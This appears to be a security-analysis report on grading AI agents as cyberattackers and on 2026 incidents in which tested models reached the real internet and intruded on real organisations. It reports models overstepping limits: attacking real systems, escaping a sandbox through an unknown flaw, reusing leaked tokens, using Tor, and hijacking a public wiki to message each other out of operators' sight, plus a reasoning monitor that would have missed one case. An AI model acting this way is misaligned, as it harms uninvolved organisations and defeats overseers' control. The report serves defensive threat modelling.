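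At $168, about a sixth of the OC1 limit, the budget grade is OC1, but that figure covers only running a model that somebody else had already paid to train. RAND warns about the same problem with state attackers, for whom one more attack costs far less than the tools and infrastructure behind it. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and GPT-6.2 Astra presumably cost more. Including training would raise the budget grade from OC1 to OC5. The $168 figure is the right one for a threat model that begins with the AI already running, because it determines how many attacks the AI can afford.

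The median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours. If 25 of every 26 tokens were input, the ratio that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's use of AI, the model wrote about 51 tokens a second, a normal speed for one instance. Counted as one worker for 15.4 hours, the run used less labour than OC1's "several days". But the workforce formula also includes how fast the model works compared with a person. At five times human speed, the run contains 77 hours of work, or about two working weeks for one person, which is closer to OC2. Ten professionals work about 5,200 hours in three months, so the run would match OC3's labour only if the model worked about 340 times as fast as they do. Nobody can tell which multiple is right without knowing how long human experts would take on the same network.

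The skill grade has to be at least OC3, because a company wouldn't expect a lone generalist to invent new techniques against a network that experts had reviewed. It is unclear how much higher the grade should be. OC4 includes specialists in recruiting spies and in physical operations, and the test involved neither. OC5 requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the slightly older model on real software and hardware, where it solved 30% of the challenges rated "Medium", 39% of those rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite". The higher score on Hard than on Medium could be chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard, so the difficulty ratings may not put tasks in the right order for an AI.

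None of RAND's levels matches the access GPT-6.2 Astra had. RAND's outsiders at OC1 to OC3 start with no access, and its OC3 insiders may have a senior researcher's logins. GPT-6.2 Astra had no logins but could reach services that an outsider shouldn't be able to reach. The access grade also depends least on the model, since an engineer could have lowered it to an ordinary outsider's in a few minutes by correcting the router.

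### Whether a single level misleads

OC3 is the most defensible single level for this attack. RAND's definitions cover operations "comparable to" the human teams they describe, so it is reasonable to grade the attack by what the AI achieved. A company that prepared for OC3 would be far better protected than one that prepared for OC1 because of the $168 figure.

But "OC3" also suggests an attack that is slow, expensive and therefore fairly rare. A syndicate that spends a million dollars on one target can't spend as much on each of the next thousand. At $168 a run, a million dollars pays for about 5,950 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, or roughly 92,000 hours of agent work. That is nearly 18 times the hours ten professionals work in three months. RAND notes that its scores describe a single operation and that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If a company's defences stop 95% of OC3 attacks,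 the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% with two attacks a year and nearly 100% with 200 independent attacks. Copies of one model share blind spots, so the true figure could be much lower, but the company can't estimate it from the OC level alone.

The level is also misleading about how long an attack takes. A team that reviews its alerts every Monday has several chances to catch intruders who need months, but a median Zero Energy run that began on Friday evening would be over by Saturday morning, before the next review.

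Neither OC3 nor OC4 on RAND's scale fits a research agent working inside its developer, which may have a senior researcher's access, a professional's hacking skill and thousands of instances. OC3 includes insiders with little expertise and experts with no access, so a company that has reached SL3 may have planned for each separately and still be unprepared for an agent with both access and expertise. If the company treated the agent as OC4, it would also pay for protection against spies and burglars, most of which does nothing to restrain an agent that is already logged in.

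There is still a good case for keeping the single level. Nevo and colleagues wanted companies and policymakers to have a shared language for discussing what a company's security measures achieve. "Secure against OC3" fits in a law or contract, unlike four grades with explanations attached. The five levels also lead directly to five lists of measures, whereas four resources with five levels each would allow 625 combinations, too many to write a list for each. Separate grades could even make it easier for a company to be evasive, for example by announcing that its agents rate only OC1 for budget.

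Nevo and colleagues don't claim that the scale fits every attacker. They advise readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust their defences where the expected threat differs from it. Much of the trouble comes from people quoting the level without the adjustment.

The best of these arguments is that OC levels provide a shared language, but this holds only if both sides mean the same thing by a level. A company might call its agent OC1 because a run costs $168, while a regulator calls the same agent OC3 because of what the run achieves, and each could cite part of RAND's definition. At the least, anyone who applies an OC level to an AI should state whether it describes the resources the AI has or the human operation it can match.

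An analyst can work around the 625 combinations because RAND chose its security measures attack by attack. The analyst can do the same for an AI by scoring each of the 38 attacks against the AI's actual resources. A laptop agent without access to weight files might score high on finding flaws in code, low on stealing credentials it cannot reach, and 1 on an armed break-in. The company then adopts the defences against every attack that scores above 1. This method still matches security measures to attackers, but it does not assume that money, labour, skill and access rise together.

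Scoring each type of agent separately takes more work, because someone has to produce 38 scores for each one and revise them when the model or its access changes. RAND's 32 interviewees were very unsure about the attacks specific to AI, and the scores for an AI attacker would probably be even less certain. For a company with a few types of agent, the work is still manageable, and many of the scores will be obvious.

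Grading each resource separately is an alternative that takes less work. The budget grade helps a defender estimate how many attempts to expect, and the labour grade how many targets an attacker can work on at once. The skill grade indicates how strong the technical barriers have to be, and the access grade shows which of them the attacker has already passed. A company that wants to rely on a low grade should have to show that having so little of that resource would stop the attacker. The attack in Zero Energy cost so little that a small budget wouldn't have prevented it.

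OpenAI already grades skill separately from resources. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The definition includes no budget or headcount, so it suits AI better than RAND's levels do. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers its own results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rating leaves out the model's access, so a threat model also needs a resource profile.

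A single level is enough when the four grades nearly agree. For example, a small open-weight model with poor hacking skills, a hobbyist's server and $500 is OC1 on all four. When the grades are two or more levels apart, as they are for GPT-6.2 Astra, the analyst should report them separately.

According to Thesis9, AISI's next version of the range will test models once from outside the network and once with an existing foothold. This will make one of the grades easier to interpret. If a model succeeds only from the foothold, the network's owners should concentrate on keeping intruders out and limiting what their own agents can reach. If it succeeds from both, removing an agent's starting access would protect the network much less than they might hope.

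## How assumptions about an AI's opportunities turn out wrong or out of date

When AISI ran Zero Energy, the models' resource profile was wrong from the start because a misconfigured router gave them a path that nobody had planned. Other profiles are accurate at first but become wrong when someone adds a tool, a better model replaces the old one, or the outside world changes. A check on the first day can catch the first kind of error, but only later checks can catch the second.

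### Tests with an unplanned internet connection

Most of the public evidence about false profiles comes from cybersecurity tests that the evaluation company Irregular built for AI developers. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. The developers believed the test machines had no internet connection, but some had one, and in a few runs the models entered the systems of real organisations.

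Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was wrong, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

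Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. The incident dates from January, so the false assumption had lasted about half a year. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

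OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it about a similar case on 29 July. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that Meta's case was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Google's three cases happened in May. Irregular says it notified the affected developers in late July, but Google did not confirm its cases until 18 September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

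| Whose models | Access the testers assumed | Access the models had | How the difference came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | No internet | Open internet | Anthropic searched its records in July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | No internet | Open internet | Staff found missed transcripts in August |
| OpenAI | No internet | Open internet | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
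| Meta | No internet | Open internet | Irregular notified developers in late July |
| Google, three cases | No internet | Open internet | Irregular notified developers in late July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in AISI's tests | Open internet | Open internet | There was no difference in access; AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July |

Incident counts understate how often profiles are wrong. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a real intrusion, about 1 in 23,500, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. These rates leave out every run in which the connection was open but the model did no harm with it. When Anthropic reviewed its own recent tests, it found various wrong settings that models had used, though none had led to an intrusion elsewhere.

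The incidents usually happened late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, so a short trial run would probably have shown no problem. Trying to open a public website from the test machine would have revealed the error within a minute.

The developers and Irregular may also have been working from different profiles. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically did have internet access. It is unclear how many test scenarios had the fault. Irregular traces it to one, in which a fictional company's name matched a real domain, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. If Anthropic is right, retiring one scenario would not have fixed the problem.

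### When the false profile is in the prompt

A model that believes it is offline may mistake a real website for part of the exercise. In July Anthropic gave this as the main explanation for the incidents, which it called closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. This made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

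Google, by contrast, does not consider its own cases misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), which also reports that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. This disagreement matters for prevention. If a false belief fully explains the behavior, correcting the profile is enough, but a reckless model could do harm even with an accurate profile.

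Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as fictional. The instruction doesn't block access, so the testers also have to check the connection.

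False assumptions can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Such a monitor should get its information about the agent's access from a test of the machine, since the agent may be mistaken or dishonest.

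### AISI's assumption about what models would do

AISI had described its models' access correctly. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

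AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with alignment training how they could use the internet. A newer model used the same access in a way AISI hadn't anticipated, which an up-to-date list of tools and connections would not have revealed.

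This case is some evidence that false prompts don't fully explain the other incidents, since Mythos 5 also overstepped its task here, where the open connection was intended. But AISI cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real. Some of AISI's prompts had also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the exercise within its limits.

AISI discovered the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The activity began on 25 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and they contained the incident within about an hour. Staff who know a connection is open may be more likely to watch it. AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. Tor traffic is unusual enough to trigger an alarm.

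Agents can also change each other's starting positions by leaving behind resources that a profile written before the first run could not have listed. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI found that later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

In another case, OpenAI's agents had web access for a research task, and that access was supposed to be controlled. Willison describes how they discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there. The profile would have needed to specify whether agents could write to websites as well as read them.

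### The European Commission's response

Foo reported on 31 July that the European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act.

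In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Commission was assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The AI Office can also require a company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw a model from the market, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

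*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, and that some of them argue a research exemption excludes them. If that reading is correct, a company could have to describe accurately what its released model can access but not have to tell regulators what the same model can access in a test with its safeguards switched off, even though the second description would have been more useful in 2026.

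Late reporting is another problem. OpenAI has filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over to message each other. This is apparently the case Willison describes. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. The takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when it received the report.

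### How quickly agents have spread

Even an accurate profile goes out of date faster as people connect more agents to more things. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by academic researchers published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

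People have also changed how they use the same product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from February 2026, examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a person interrupts it. Most stretches last less than a minute, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5%, so many had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A threat model's entry for human review that was right for a new employee may therefore be wrong a few months later, even if company policy hasn't changed.

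Adding tools has become easier too. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. By December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, each offering a model one or more tools or sources of data. If an agent can connect to new servers by itself, a list of its tools can go out of date after it is made.

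The fastest change came with OpenClaw, a free personal agent that runs on the user's machine and takes instructions through messaging apps. Users can give it access to their files, email and command line. Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025, and by the end of January 2026 more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened on 28 January and within days displayed a count of about 1.5 million registered agents.

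The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind those accounts, and that an exposed database let outsiders take them over. The number of accounts was therefore a poor measure of the number of independent agents. Even so, a threat model written at Christmas 2025 could reasonably have assumed that personal agents had no common meeting place, and that assumption was false five weeks later.

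Weekly users of OpenAI's agent products more than tripled between July and the end of September, so a company that reviewed its assumptions once a year could have missed nearly all of that increase.

### Five assumptions that no longer hold

The table shows when each of five assumptions behind tests and threat models from 2023 to 2025 stopped being true. Some were explicit, and others were implicit in how researchers set up a test.

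| Assumption | Where it appears | When it ceased to hold | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person has to operate the browser for the model | The TaskRabbit test of 2023 | October 2024 | Anthropic released a model that could use a screen, mouse and keyboard |
| Someone has to provide a machine before a model can copy itself there | Replication tests of 2025 | By May 2026, for poorly defended machines | Palisade's agents broke into the target themselves |
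| Separate runs share only the channels their operator provides | Tests that treat each run as independent | By spring 2026 | OpenAI's agents left messages on a public wiki |
| An isolated test environment keeps the model in | Cybersecurity tests from 2025 | By July 2026 | OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw |
| Open internet access is an acceptable risk in a test | AISI's tests of earlier models | By 25 July 2026 | Agents acted against real people and organisations |

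Only the first date is exact, because it is the date of a product launch. Each of the others is the latest date on which the assumption could have become false. An assumption about what models can't do may have been false for months before a test or an accident revealed it. Analysts can learn about product launches from the news, but they have to test models to keep up with their abilities.

Other early assumptions still hold. An AI system can't open an ordinary American bank account on its own and, as of mid-2026, couldn't earn enough by selling services to other agents to pay for a large server. METR's finding that rogue deployments could not survive a determined effort to shut them down dates from March 2026, so an analyst should treat it as unverified.

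Sharkey and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model can have dangerous affordances before its release. That warning has held up best, since several of the models in the 2026 incidents had not yet been released to the public.

### Dates, signs and events

A profile is easier to keep current if each assumption has a date, an observable sign that it has failed, and an event that forces someone to check it again. The entries below are examples.

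| Assumption | Last checked | Sign that it has failed | Event that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test machine can't reach the internet | 1 December, by trying | Traffic to any public address | Every new run |
| The target company is fictional | 1 December, by looking up its name | The name leads to a real website | Every new run |
| Separate runs can't exchange messages | 10 November, with a random word | Several runs open the same outside page | The agent gets a tool that can write |
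| The user approves each command | 24 November, from the logs | More than 5% of commands run without approval | An update adds automatic approval |
| The model can't leave its sandbox | 10 November, in a supervised attempt | A command runs on an outside machine | A new model, or news of an escape elsewhere |

The second row comes from Irregular's experience. Anyone can register a new domain, so a fictional name can become real even if the test hasn't changed. Irregular now recommends revalidating a test before each run. The last event in the table has already proved useful, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

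Anthropic asks outside partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Another check is whether the model can solve the task at all, because agents that can't reach the intended target often look for another one. These checks take time, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation.

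Removing access is sometimes simpler than continuing to check it. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. But CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular argues some tests need controlled access to be realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do with a connection.

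### When to review

A company can review its profiles at fixed intervals or whenever something material changes, but these two approaches fail in different ways. It can also assume the most permissive case from the start.

Suppose a company's agents go through 20 material changes a year. Staff notice 15 as they happen and miss the other five, such as a wrong network setting. A full review takes two working days and finds every error. Checking a single changed entry takes half a day.

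| Method | Staff days per year | Total weeks that entries are wrong in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review every quarter | 8 | 130 |
| Check each change that staff notice | 7.5 | 130 |
| Both | 15.5 | 33 |

With quarterly reviews, each of the 20 errors lasts 6.5 weeks on average. Checking entries when staff notice a change corrects 15 of the errors immediately, but the other five last an average of 26 weeks in the first year and remain when the second begins. In the second year, this method's total rises to 390 weeks of error. Using both methods takes about twice as much work as either alone and removes three-quarters of the first year's errors. The calculation assumes that staff test the entries in each full review. If they only reread the old profile, they will probably copy its errors into the new one.

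The European Code of Practice combines the two methods. A company has to update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include changes in affordances, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses, including those with similar models. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed model. It also has to send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when the model and its risks haven't changed.

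The Code also requires evaluations to match how people are expected to use the model, including its tools and the software around it. This is meant to stop a company from testing a model with fewer tools than its customers will give it. In the incidents of 2026, by contrast, the models had more access during testing than the testers intended.

Meta followed the principle of review on material change when it evaluated Muse Spark 1.1 in light of the model's increased affordances. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the same model got onto the internet during Irregular's test. Even a careful review of what a product can reach doesn't guarantee that someone has checked what the model can reach in a test. A review that depends on noticing changes also could not have caught the open connection, because nobody knew about it.

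The third method avoids most of these errors by treating every agent as if it had the widest access that any agent might have. The analysis then still holds if an agent has an unnoticed connection, because the analyst has already assumed one. The drawback is that the company takes unnecessary precautions. If 10 of its 1,000 agents can reach the internet, and monitoring a connected agent costs $500 a year, the company spends $500,000 a year to monitor them all, when monitoring only the 10 connected agents would cost $5,000. It may also turn down useful work that would have been safe.

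An analyst who assumes the most permissive access can still have an outdated view of the model. AISI knew that its agents had access to the open internet, and the agents still surprised it. What counts as the most permissive access also changes over time. An analyst who imagined the best-connected personal agent in 2024 would probably not have given it a social network full of other agents.

Different entries therefore call for different methods. A company usually knows when it changes tools, credentials and spending limits, so it can review those entries then. It should test network limits and other barriers before each risky run, since these can fail without anyone noticing. Where a single error could lead to irreversible harm, such as in judging whether an agent can copy the weights out, the company should assume the agent can, even if that means extra precautions. Whenever a new model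 arrives, the company should repeat the tests of what an agent can do with its access, even if no permissions have changed.
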